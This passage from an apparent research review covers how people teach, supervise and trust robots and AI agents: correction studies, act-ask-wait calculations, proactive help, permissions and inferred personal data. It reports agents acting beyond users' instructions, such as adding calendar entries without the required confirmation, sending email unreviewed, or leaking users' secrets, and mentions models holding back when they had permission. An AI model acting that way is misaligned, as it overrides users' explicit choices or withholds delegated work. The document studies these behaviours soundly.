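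The right information for an agent to show also depends on its teacher's mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose one parent teaches a robot where the cutlery goes, and the other later teaches it that the mug goes behind the plate. The first parent may waste time teaching it about the mug again. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people take turns with a simulated co-teacher, whose lessons they didn't see. The learner gave them either no information, a summary of its average belief, or a statement chosen to correct their outdated beliefs about it. The tailored statements produced the best final result. But in the rounds that participants taught, these statements beat no information but did not beat the summary, so a summary may be good enough in practice.

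### The chair-assembly experiment

Habibian and colleagues end their review with an experiment of their own, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to fit the legs of a simple chair. The robot began with a rough idea of the task from a few demonstrations. When it went wrong, participants could stop the arm and move it to the right place, and the robot retrained itself on their corrections. Each person taught it in three conditions:

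- *No display.* People had only the robot's movements to go by.
- *Screen.* A monitor showed a simulated arm and coloured spheres at the places the robot had learned to reach, green where it was confident and red where it was unsure.
- *Headset and wristband.* An augmented reality headset placed markers in the real workspace, and an inflatable band squeezed the wrist when the robot approached a point it was unsure about.

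The robot estimated its own confidence by training several copies of its neural network from different random starting points and comparing the actions they proposed. Near agreement counted as confidence, and disagreement as uncertainty.

| | No display | Screen | Headset and wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misread which leg the robot was working on | 35% of trials | 0% | 0% |
| Robot's error after teaching | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
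| Trust compared with no display | n/a | Significantly higher | Higher, but not significantly |
| Ease of interpreting the feedback compared with no display | n/a | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The result in the first row probably explains much of the result in the second. In one trial without a display, the robot was reaching for the leftmost leg when the participant moved it to the rightmost one. The participant was trying to teach the robot, but the correction concerned a part of the task that the robot wasn't attempting.

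The reason trust rose is less clear. The robots with displays also learned better, so people may have trusted them for their accuracy rather than for showing what they had learned. But accuracy can't fully explain the rise, because the robot learned best with the headset and wristband, yet only the screen raised trust significantly. Several participants found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, which may have affected their other ratings. With 12 participants, the experiment can't separate these explanations, so its result on teaching is more convincing than its result on trust.

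### Why silence isn't approval

People's opinion of an agent also affects when they correct it. In the correction study, Wang and colleagues asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in holes of the same colour, 64 times each. The competent robot planned a correct placement in 75% of trials and the incompetent one in 25%. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a script. They expected people to trust the competent robot and let more of its mistakes pass, but people let fewer of them pass than they did with the incompetent robot.

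| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Good placements that people "corrected" anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the path left when people stepped in (predictable motion) | 4.6% | 14.2% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against fatigue as an explanation, even though the incompetent robot planned 48 mistakes and the competent one only 16.

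Many learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval, and these rates show how far that can mislead an agent. With the incompetent robot, people would have left about 5 of the 48 mistakes and nearly all of the 16 good placements uncorrected, so about a quarter of the uncorrected trials would be mistakes. With the competent robot, about 1% would be. Wang and colleagues report different figures, 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and they advise treating silence as less reliable when the robot is competent. Those figures don't fit their own rates of missed corrections, which imply that silence is less reliable when the robot is incompetent.

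This looks like the reverse of the threat-search model, in which a trusting person's acceptance revealed almost nothing. Searchers couldn't see whether a house contained a threat, so they had reason to defer to a robot they trusted, whereas participants in this task could see when a red shape was heading for a blue hole. Silence probably means more when the user can easily judge the agent's work and is paying attention. These participants had no other job and believed that their pay depended on the robot's success. A user who leaves an assistant to work alone may be silent only because they haven't looked.

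The results also only partly support the worry that people will stop teaching an agent they have a low opinion of. People still gave the incompetent robot far more useful corrections, about 43 per person compared with 16. However, they let more of its mistakes pass without comment, and a robot that treated silence as approval would have learned to repeat them.

### What a display costs and what it can hide

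Displays take attention away from the task. One participant in the chair experiment found the screen distracting because they had to take their eyes "off of the robot". In an earlier study cited by Habibian and colleagues, denser feedback made people more aware of the situation but also increased their mental workload. Belsare and colleagues limited their spoken display to candidates with more than 40% confidence so that the robot wouldn't talk too much. An office assistant that announced every new guess about its user would soon become a nuisance, even if its guesses were accurate.

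A display could also make people trust an agent that has learned the wrong thing. The risk probably depends on what the display shows. Users can recognise a mistake at once when they see a box around the wrong cup, and in the shared-autonomy study such displays helped people and the robot to agree. A confidence signal is harder to check. In the chair experiment, a green sphere meant only that the copies of the network agreed with each other. All the copies learned from the same corrections, so a consistent error by the teacher could have led them to agree on the wrong place.

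Belsare and colleagues varied how much of the robot's belief people saw, and Habibian and colleagues varied how they saw it. Neither team deliberately gave the robot a false belief and displayed it with high confidence, so it is unclear how much people would trust a green light when the robot has learned the wrong preference. A written summary carries a similar risk. A user may approve the rule "book aisle seats" because it is true of their long flights, without noticing that the assistant also applies it to short ones, where they like the window.

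## When the agent acts, asks or waits

When a user buys a ticket, an assistant that has learned the rule "book aisle seats" can choose the seat, ask first or leave the choice to the user. Even if it is fairly sure of the preference, it has to weigh the harm a mistake would do against the annoyance of an interruption.

### Weighing the options

In *Principles of mixed-initiative user interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz treated the choice between acting, asking and waiting as a problem of expected value. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the computer can start an action. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes Horvitz's calendar assistant, LookOut, which analysed text to predict when its user might want to schedule an event.

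Suppose the right seat saves the user five minutes, a wrong one takes ten minutes to change, and a question takes one minute to answer.

| | Guess is right | Guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +5 | −10 |
| Ask | +4 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

If the agent is 80% sure, acting gains 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, and asking gains 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. At 95%, acting gains 4.25 minutes and asking 3.75. At 10%, both lose time and the agent should wait. In general, let $p$ be the probability that the guess is right, $b$ the benefit of correct help, $c$ the cost of an error and $k$ the cost of a question. The expected values are

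$$\text{act: } pb-(1-p)c, \qquad \text{ask: } pb-k, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.$$

Asking beats waiting when $p > k/b$, and acting beats asking when $p > 1 - k/c$. A costlier error raises the second threshold:

| Time to undo an error | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | below 20% | 20–50% | above 50% |
| 10 minutes | below 20% | 20–90% | above 90% |
| 60 minutes | below 20% | 20–98% | above 98% |

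The benefit $b$ doesn't appear in the threshold for acting, because the user gets it either way. A more valuable task is therefore a reason to ask rather than wait, but not to act without asking. The break-even figures earlier in the report compared helping only with doing nothing. If the agent can't ask, it should choose the seat once it is 67% sure. If it can ask a one-minute question, it should be 90% sure before choosing without asking.

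Questions can also take too long to be worth asking. If each one takes three minutes, the agent should ask only when it is between 60% and 70% sure. If each takes more than three minutes and 20 seconds, it should never ask.

All this assumes that the user is there to answer, answers correctly, and loses nothing if the agent waits. The agent's confidence also has to match how often it is right. An agent that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time will choose the seat itself and gain two minutes on average, when asking would have gained three.

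### Finding the right moment

Even correct help can come at a bad time, and human helpers find timing hard too. In a preliminary study for *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) had a researcher pose as an AI assistant while 14 people explored a data dashboard. The researcher watched their screens, listened to them think aloud and decided when to offer unrequested help. People used it in 38 of 70 cases. The help they didn't use was often of a useful kind but badly timed or unwelcome.

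Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tried to find the moment with sensors. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while a program tracked their mouse movements and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal. When its estimate of mental overload passed a threshold, it offered an explanation from a language model. The threshold started at 12 and moved after every question:

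| | Answer was correct | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help offered | +1 | −4 |
| Help accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Help declined | +4 | +2 |

The program offers help less often when its threshold is higher. It lowered the threshold a lot after someone answered wrongly without help, and raised it a lot after someone declined help and answered correctly. Each participant also tried a misaligned version, which reversed these changes, and one that changed the threshold at random.

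| | Aligned | Misaligned | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Offers in 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Share of offers accepted | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Dependability | 3.60 | 3.10 | 3.32 |
| Benevolence (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

All the differences from the aligned version are statistically significant except those in the number of offers. The 21% improvement in accuracy claimed in the abstract is measured against the opening calibration block, where people scored 41%. The improvement over the other two versions was 7 to 11 percentage points.

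Some of that gain may come from more help rather than better timing, since people accepted about ten explanations with the aligned version and six or seven with the others. The other versions were also deliberately bad. The median participant got 16 offers with the misaligned version, but the average was 11.5, which suggests that the reversed rule offered help to some people almost constantly and to others hardly ever. A fixed threshold would have been a fairer comparison. The aligned rule also depends on knowing whether each answer was correct, which an assistant helping with someone's own work seldom knows.

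The benevolence result is interesting because the same model produced the explanations every time. In the handover study described earlier, people rated a robot that grasped objects awkwardly as less competent but not less benevolent. People may, however, see bad timing as a sign that the system isn't paying attention to them. One of the three benevolence items measured whether people thought the system was interested in understanding their needs and preferences.

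A much simpler approach is to let the user set the rule for when the agent acts. Luo and colleagues gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles to solve. Participants started each puzzle with three dollars and lost one cent per second and five cents for every move the AI made for them. One group could call for help with a button. A second group set a timer before each puzzle, for example to have the AI make five moves after ten seconds of inactivity. The third group had no help.

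The groups made similar progress on the puzzles. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and the button group at 4.1, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.097). It became significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got. Ratings of the quality of the help followed the same pattern. This is weak evidence that people viewed the timer more positively, especially because the type of help could have affected both of the factors the researchers adjusted for.

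Still, help that started by itself doesn't seem to have put people off. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, cite work by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people can resist delegation when the system starts it and feel more in control when they start it themselves. The timer may have avoided this resistance because people had chosen the delay and the number of moves. Two people in the button group asked for something like the timer without knowing it existed, and one in the timer group wanted a button. When people want help may also depend on their strategy. In the group without help, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves said they would prefer help on demand, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error wanted it to appear after failed attempts.

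An agent can also do work at one time and present it later. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals about help that an agent could prepare overnight. In one scenario, a user has ten units of AI allowance left and needs eight to finish a job application. The agent could spend six now on a write-up for the next application, leaving too few for the current one, or do that work overnight after the allowance renews. Across three such scenarios, people would accept correct help that interfered with their current task only 26.7% of the time, but would accept overnight help 97.8% of the time, even if it contained errors to fix in the morning.

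That contrast isn't surprising, because the immediate help did real damage. A milder case is more informative. Immediate help there needed only ten minutes of review and threatened neither the deadline nor the allowance, yet people still preferred the overnight version 64.4% of the time. In the calculation, preparing work in advance and showing it at a natural break lowers $k$, the penalty for interrupting.

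### Silence that people can inspect

When an agent waits, the user can't tell whether it has decided not to help, is still working or has stopped. After their preliminary study, Khan and colleagues built SpotMe, a browser assistant that records its reasons for staying silent. Every 15 seconds, it reviews the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity, then chooses whether to stay silent, ask or help directly.

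SpotMe's instructions express Horvitz's approach in words rather than numbers. A language model first identifies one specific thing it could do, then weighs how strong the evidence is, what the help would add, what harm staying silent would do, and what harm stepping in would do if it had misread the situation. If it steps in, it asks a short question when the answer would settle an important uncertainty, and otherwise helps at once. For example, if someone says that 70% of the incidents on a chart involved Black people and the chart shows 35%, it corrects them directly.

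Sixteen people used SpotMe to explore a dashboard about fatal police use of force. They first received its help, then read its record of decisions, and finally chose their own settings. Before reading the record, some had thought its silences were lag or that it was waiting for a question. Afterwards, all 16 agreed at least somewhat that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how it worked.

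Participants who understood a decision didn't always agree with it. One accepted SpotMe's silence in one situation, but in another wanted it to speak up the next time something similar happened. Five participants wondered how SpotMe got from what it had sensed to a conclusion about them, such as how clicks and cursor movements could show that they were confused. A list of evidence doesn't explain the inference, just as a green light in the chair-assembly experiment didn't show what the robot's confidence was based on.

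Seven people chose a final setting that let SpotMe help directly, four wanted it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent unless called on. The other three said it depended on the situation. Their reasons match the terms of the calculation fairly well. One person allowed direct help because answering a question each time would be tedious, which means a high $k$. Others wanted it to ask first so that they could finish their own thought, and interrupting that thought is a drawback even when the help is correct. One of those who chose silence still wanted SpotMe to step in if they were completely misreading the data, because waiting would then have a downside.

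Nine people let SpotMe keep watching the screen, listening and tracking input, but four of them allowed it only to ask or stay silent. So designers shouldn't assume that someone who shares a lot of information also wants a lot of unrequested help. Some participants changed their behaviour to suit the assistant. One highlighted text on purpose because he knew SpotMe tracked his clicks. Deliberate signals like this could make it easier for an agent to infer what users want, but an agent that treats every action as part of the task would misread them.

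Everyone saw the record before choosing their settings, so the study can't show whether the record changed what people chose. They also chose after a single session of about 90 minutes on a researcher's computer. They might be more restrictive on their own machines, with their own messages open.

### Doing more than the user allowed

The harm discussed so far comes from wrong guesses, but a user may also object when the agent does the right thing without permission. Oh and colleagues use the term "intervention depth" for how far an agent goes on its own. The agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest an action for the user to review, or carry out the action itself.

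To test how depth affects trust, the 30 participants read simulated logs, each covering a week with an agent, and imagined being the user. In one log, someone taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterwards. The session is correct and doesn't clash with anything. In other logs, the agent had permission to go ahead but kept asking. The results were correct in every log, so only how well the agent followed the user's instructions varied.

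Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. When the agent stopped following the user's instructions, trust fell by 1.86 points on average. When it followed them again, trust rose by 1.27. In logs where the agent followed the instructions, broke them and then followed them again, average trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although people rated the appropriateness of the last intervention 4.71 out of 5. This resembles the earlier models in which a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, except that here nothing had gone wrong with the task.

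The figures for that sequence probably come from only some of the participants. Thirty whole-number ratings can't average 4.71, but all three averages fit a group of seven, or a multiple of seven. More importantly, the participants read about an agent rather than using one. The log repeated the user's instruction shortly before the agent broke it, and the questionnaire reminded participants of their previous rating. Both could have made the breach more noticeable than it would be in a busy week. But the participants had nothing of their own at stake, so real users might react more strongly.

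In another part of the study, people chose between an agent that followed the user's instructions but made a small mistake, such as leaving one translation out of its notes, and one that made no mistakes but did more or less than the user had asked. When the user had asked to approve things first, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked, despite its mistake. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, only 15.0% went to the agent that did so, and the rest went to the one that asked needlessly but got everything right. In these scenarios, people objected more to an agent that did too much than to one that did too little.

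The calculation can include this. Let $a$ be the cost to the user of the agent acting without permission, whether or not its guess is right. Acting is now worth $pb-(1-p)c-a$, and it beats asking only when

$$(1-p)\,c + a < k.$$

If $a$ is larger than $k$, the agent should ask, no matter how sure it is. Better goal inference can reduce the first term but not the second. So an agent that learns its user's wishes perfectly could still lose their trust if it treated knowing what they want as permission to do it.

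Current agents aren't good at judging depth. Oh and colleagues tested nine language models with simulated users who differed in how much they wanted to delegate. The best, Claude Opus 5, chose the depth that the user preferred 52.4% of the time, and the others did so 39 to 51% of the time. The models did better with users who wanted to review things than with users who wanted to delegate, so they often held back when they had permission to go ahead. Judging by how people reacted to the two kinds of error, holding back is less harmful, though a user who has delegated a job to save time may disagree.

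### Twenty students and an email

Pochampally and colleagues studied permission by having twenty computer science students use an agent, OpenClaw. The students gave it five everyday tasks, using folders of made-up documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
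| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The same people trusted the same agent to different degrees within one 45-minute session. This is some evidence of what Lee and See called functional specificity, although we can't tell from the ratings whether each level of trust was deserved. All 20 students wrote that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that people regret an action they hadn't authorised, even though they accept that the agent did it well.

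The evidence for that distinction is mixed. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so worse output may explain part of the drop in trust. The researchers asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which makes remarks about risk more likely. The agent also didn't clearly exceed its instructions, since the task was to have it draft and send the email. One student acknowledged having told it to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Some students seem to have expected a final check before the agent sent any message to another person, even when they had asked it to send the message.

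In the schedule task, the agent saved a file that nobody had asked for, and 8 of the 20 students mentioned being surprised. The file was useful and easy to delete. One student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it, which suggests a simple notice might have been enough.

The researchers conclude that people withdraw trust when an action can't be undone and other people can see it, rather than when the stakes are high. They had rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet it scored much like the easy ones. But the agent only identified the right file without submitting it, so the student could still catch a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways. A stronger test would have the agent send an email that it could recall within an hour, or submit an assignment that only the student could see.

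### Approving a plan

Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews of what the agent intends to do, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. Asking people to approve an action only prevents the errors they notice, and Pochampally and colleagues cite two studies that give reason to doubt they will notice enough. A 2025 study by He and colleagues of language-model agents as daily assistants found that people easily misplace their trust when a plan seems plausible but contains subtle errors. Virk and Liu found that people who don't program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

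The calculation shows how much this matters. If the user catches a wrong guess with probability $d$, asking prevents only that share of the errors, and the threshold for acting (leaving aside the cost of acting without permission) becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{d\,c}.$$

In the seat example, the threshold falls from 90% to 80% if the user notices only half of the wrong seats. If they notice only one in ten, asking gains nothing over acting at any level of confidence, because the question takes a minute and prevents at most a minute of expected loss. But that doesn't make acting safe. The agent should instead make serious errors easier to notice, for instance by showing an email's recipient and exact wording rather than just "email the professor".

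The timing of the user's involvement also matters. Users who approve a whole plan at the start interrupt their work only once, but later steps often depend on what the agent finds along the way. If they approve every step, they lose much of the benefit of delegating. The web-agent study described earlier suggests a middle course, in which the agent asks only when the user is likely to step in. Pochampally and colleagues suggest showing the preview between preparation and execution, such as just before an email goes out.

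They also propose separate permissions for different kinds of action. An agent might search files without asking, ask once before writing them and ask every time before sending email. This fits their results, which differed between tasks, but they warn that with too many settings, people may allow or block everything.

A learning agent could instead infer these permissions from what its user approves and rejects, a possibility Pochampally and colleagues raised but didn't test. As in the threat-search task, approval from a trusting user is weak evidence. Someone who approves 50 emails in a row may have stopped reading after the tenth, and the agent might then start sending emails on its own when nobody is checking them. None of the five studies in this section had sessions longer than about 90 minutes, so they can't show how soon people stop reading previews. Users may also object to such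 inferences, as one SpotMe user did when an earlier negative comment seemed to influence what the assistant did later. An agent could avoid both problems by asking directly for wider permissions: "You've approved the last 50 replies to newsletters. Should I send these without asking from now on?"

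## Personal information the agent infers and remembers

An agent that extends its own permissions after its user approves 50 emails is acting on a preference the user never stated. Language-model assistants can infer much more personal things from ordinary requests. A user may be glad that an assistant remembers their seat preference but uncomfortable if it concludes that they are lonely.

### From a message to a picture of the user

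*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from inference. Memory is what the user has told the system. An assistant may store it as short statements or look up old conversations when a new request seems related. Inference adds conclusions the user never stated.

For example, a woman asks an assistant for help with a sick-leave note to her manager. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send some work to a client tonight. The assistant first extracts these facts, then combines them with general knowledge about health and workplaces, which suggests that she may have an ongoing illness and feel under pressure to work while sick. She may not realize that the assistant could draw either conclusion from what she typed.

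Stored information affects the user only if the system uses it in a decision. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, call the information used the user model. It can be a selection of old records, a readable profile or an embedding, which is a list of numbers learned from the user's history. A user can correct the sentence "prefers short emails" but not a list of numbers. Hiding the records doesn't guarantee privacy, because the agent's choices can reveal what they contain. If an assistant arranging a team lunch suggests only vegetarian restaurants, colleagues can guess that the user is vegetarian.

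### Unwanted, wrong or in the wrong hands

A user may object that the assistant drew an inference at all, that the inference is wrong, or that someone used it in a setting the user didn't expect. To study how often and why people object, Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users upload their chat histories to a tool that generated inferences and linked each one to the messages behind it. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the tool added six that it classified as especially sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences (one was missing) from 1 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, comfort and other qualities.

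Participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort rating was 4.0. But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. Mistakes caused much of this discomfort. For example, one participant pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated details from it as facts about the participant. Participants were uncomfortable with only 15 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate (9%), compared with 22 of the roughly 34 they rated as inaccurate (about two thirds). More accurate inference should therefore remove much of the discomfort, but not all of it.

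Some accurate inferences were unwelcome because they concerned a sensitive matter, such as gender identity or unpublished research. Others seemed to be information the system didn't need, and participants rated 23 of the accurate inferences as not useful for it to have. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Average comfort with inferences that people found intrusive was lower when they were also surprising (1.74) than when they were not (3.17). Surprised participants wondered how the system had made the inference and what else it might infer.

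For the third objection, participants rated how comfortable they would be with different uses of each inference.

| Type of inference | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

People were more comfortable with the platform using inferences about their relationships than with advertisers using inferences about their interests. So the recipient and purpose of an inference seem to matter at least as much as its subject. The study paired each recipient with only one purpose, so it can't separate their effects. About half of the participants also found the idea of outside tools that act for them too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

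### The controls people asked for

Different objections call for different controls. People wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, and would sometimes accept an accurate one if they could restrict who used it. They wanted outside companies to ask before receiving anything. They also wanted information from a single task to expire when the task ended, and one participant complained that something mentioned once had become "a large core memory". An off switch for all personalization doesn't meet any of these wishes very well.

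Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing users each new inference with the messages behind it, so that they can accept or reject it before the assistant relies on it. This goes further than the editable summaries described earlier, because users can also check whether the messages support the inference. However, users would have to review every inference, and the researchers acknowledge that constant permission requests could become an unreasonable burden.

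The participants were 18 people in the United States, mostly young and familiar with AI. Half of the inferences were included because the tool considered them sensitive, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary inference causes discomfort. A research tool made the inferences, and ChatGPT may not make or keep the same ones.

### Recognizing oneself in extracted values

To correct an inference, users have to know it is wrong, which is easy enough with a job title but harder with a value. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend, with no mention of values. A language model then mapped the topics of each person's conversations and predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, such as achievement, security and care for nature. The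 participants had also filled in the questionnaire themselves.

Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the map was accurate. But in a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 preferred the chart based on their own answers to the one based on the model's predictions. On a 6-point scale, the model's scores matched theirs exactly about 30% of the time and were within one point about 64% of the time. People probably find it easier to recognize what they have been talking about than to recognize a ranking of their values.

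The model also answered personal questions as if it were the participant. Participants rated answers based on a month of their chats at 4.83 out of 6 for being "like me", only slightly higher than the 4.62 they gave answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores. The ratings covered both what an answer said and how it sounded, so an answer could score well for matching someone's tone while misstating their view.

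The model sometimes inferred that a person didn't care about something because they hadn't mentioned it. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. The model's explanation was that he didn't really think about it, and after reading this he began to agree: "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. If he had then confirmed the inference, the assistant would have recorded his agreement even though its own explanation had led him to agree.

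His first answer may not have been right, though. Another participant found she had misread some of the questions, and a third thought she had avoided strong answers out of habit. People's own reports are an imperfect check on what an agent infers, but there may be no better check when it infers their values.

People can recognize themselves in a profile without accepting every use of it. Seventeen of the 20 participants worried about companies using this technology to build value profiles.

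### An agent that gives away secrets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested how people react when an agent passes their personal information on to others. They recruited 450 people online in the United States and randomly assigned 50 to each of nine versions of an agent. Participants first supplied real information for a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family trip, including three things they wouldn't want their colleagues or relatives to know, such as a therapy appointment or a debt. The agent then wrote five messages on their behalf in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives.

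The versions combined three levels of personalization with three levels of autonomy. With full personalization, the agent had all the information, including the secrets. With privacy-aware personalization, it had everything except the secrets, and with no personalization, it had none of the information. The agent with no autonomy needed approval for every message, and the one with full autonomy sent all its messages while the participant watched. The agent with risk-contingent autonomy sent messages by itself but held a message for approval if a detector found something sensitive in it.

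Afterwards, participants rated their privacy concern, their trust in the agent and their willingness to use it again on 7-point scales. The trust score came from 12 statements, including one that the agent was dependable and one that it was deceptive. Participants also rated the agent's usefulness and their control over their information on 5-point scales, and said whether they had noticed anything sensitive in its messages.

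When people approved every message, they trusted the agent more with no personalization (β = 0.97) and with privacy-aware personalization (β = 0.88) than with full personalization. They were also less concerned about privacy, by 2.07 and 1.39 respectively. These regression coefficients appear to be points on the 7-point scales, so the differences are large.

The full-personalization agent lost trust mainly because it disclosed users' secrets. Everyone who used it saw it write at least one of their secrets into a message, and about half of all its messages contained one. The privacy-aware agent also had personal information, yet people trusted it about as much as the agent that had none, so the results don't show that people distrust personalization in general.

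### How autonomy changed the effect

Adding the interaction terms to these coefficients gives the difference from full personalization at each level of autonomy.

| Difference from full personalization | No autonomy | Risk-contingent autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, no personalization | +0.97 | +0.38 | +0.74 |
| Trust, privacy-aware | +0.88 | +0.16 | +0.95 |
| Privacy concern, no personalization | −2.07 | −0.24 | −1.21 |
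| Privacy concern, privacy-aware | −1.39 | −0.66 | −1.52 |

Personalization made less difference when the agent asked only about risky messages. Two of the four reductions in the middle column are statistically significant, those for trust in the privacy-aware agent and for privacy concern about the agent with no personal information. Full autonomy didn't significantly change any of the effects.

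Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking at the right moments protects people from the harmful effects of personalization, and their results partly support this. Among people whose agent had their secrets, those with the risk-contingent version trusted it 0.49 points more than those who approved every message, and their privacy concern was 0.79 points lower. But among people whose agent had no personal information, privacy concern was about one point higher with the risk-contingent version than with constant approval, which also narrowed the gap in concern between them and people whose agent had their secrets.

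The likely reason is that the detector had nothing to find when the agent didn't have the user's secrets. The researchers report that everyone with the risk-contingent agent received at least one request for approval. But the detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, all in other groups, so people whose risk-contingent agent didn't have their secrets were probably never asked. They would have watched it send every message, much like people with the fully autonomous agent.

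The researchers explain the benefit mainly by perceived control. Among people whose agent had their secrets, those with the risk-contingent version felt more in control than those who approved every message, by 0.48 points out of 5. People who felt more in control also trusted the agent more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval is tiring, but five messages aren't many. Perhaps an agent that stopped only at a risky message seemed able to tell what was private. Participants rated control and trust in the same questionnaire, so trusting the agent may also have made them feel more in control.

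The risk-contingent agent made people feel more in control, but there is less evidence that they really had more control. With this agent, 34 of 50 people noticed that its messages contained sensitive information, and 28 of them removed at least one secret. Among the 50 people who approved every message, 31 noticed and 30 removed at least one, so the risk-contingent agent didn't help more people protect a secret. Across all levels of autonomy, 37% of people with full personalization failed to notice information that they had marked as private only minutes earlier. The colleagues and relatives were simulated, so nobody's secrets reached a real colleague or relative, which may have softened people's reactions.

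### Why personalization can also go with more trust

Other research links personalization with more trust. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use AI chatbots for emotional support. Other ratings being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived personalization went with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation in trust (β = 0.26). This coefficient is standardized, so it can't be compared directly with those in the experiment. Perceived privacy was a stronger predictor of trust (β = 0.49). The paper also cites earlier studies in which personalization increased trust in recommendation systems and in AI-generated health advice.

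The information's sensitivity alone can't explain the conflict. People seeking emotional support from a chatbot may tell it things at least as private as a debt or a therapist's appointment. But they tell the chatbot themselves, whereas the agent in the experiment wrote people's secrets into messages meant for colleagues and relatives. This difference fits what Monteiro and colleagues found about recipients. It also fits the idea that control matters, since people choose what to confide in a chatbot, although the survey didn't measure control separately.

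Whether people see a benefit from personalization probably matters too. In the survey, personalization was the strongest predictor of how much people thought they gained from the chatbot. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were also more comfortable with inferences they found useful, and one said she could put aside being "a little creeped out" if the system saved her time. In the experiment, 89% of people found the privacy-aware agent useful, and 86% found the agent with no personal information useful. Personalization brought so little visible benefit that there was little reason for it to raise trust. None of these studies deliberately varied how much the personalization helped.

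The methods also differ. Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked people about chatbots they already used, and these users made up only 29% of the valid responses. Anyone put off by the idea of confiding in a machine would be among the other 71%. Satisfied users may also give high ratings to all three of personalization, privacy and trust. The experiment assigned people to agents at random, so it is better evidence of cause and effect, but it mostly tested the effect of a leak.

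Where people live may account for some of the difference. In the survey, the link between personalization and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, with a coefficient of 0.47. In the United Kingdom and the United States, it was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Everyone in the experiment lived in the United States, so even the survey results give little reason to expect that personalization alone would raise their trust.

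## Ratings driven by warmth, results and expectations

People can rate an assistant highly for reasons largely unrelated to its reliability. Satisfied users of emotional-support chatbots may have given high ratings to everything, and the robot that adopted people's priorities in the threat-search task may have gained trust partly by agreeing with them. Other experiments have tested more directly whether ratings depend on how friendly the agent's behaviour seems, how well the person did in the task, what the person expected beforehand, and whether the agent takes the person's side.

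### Warmth in a game of coins

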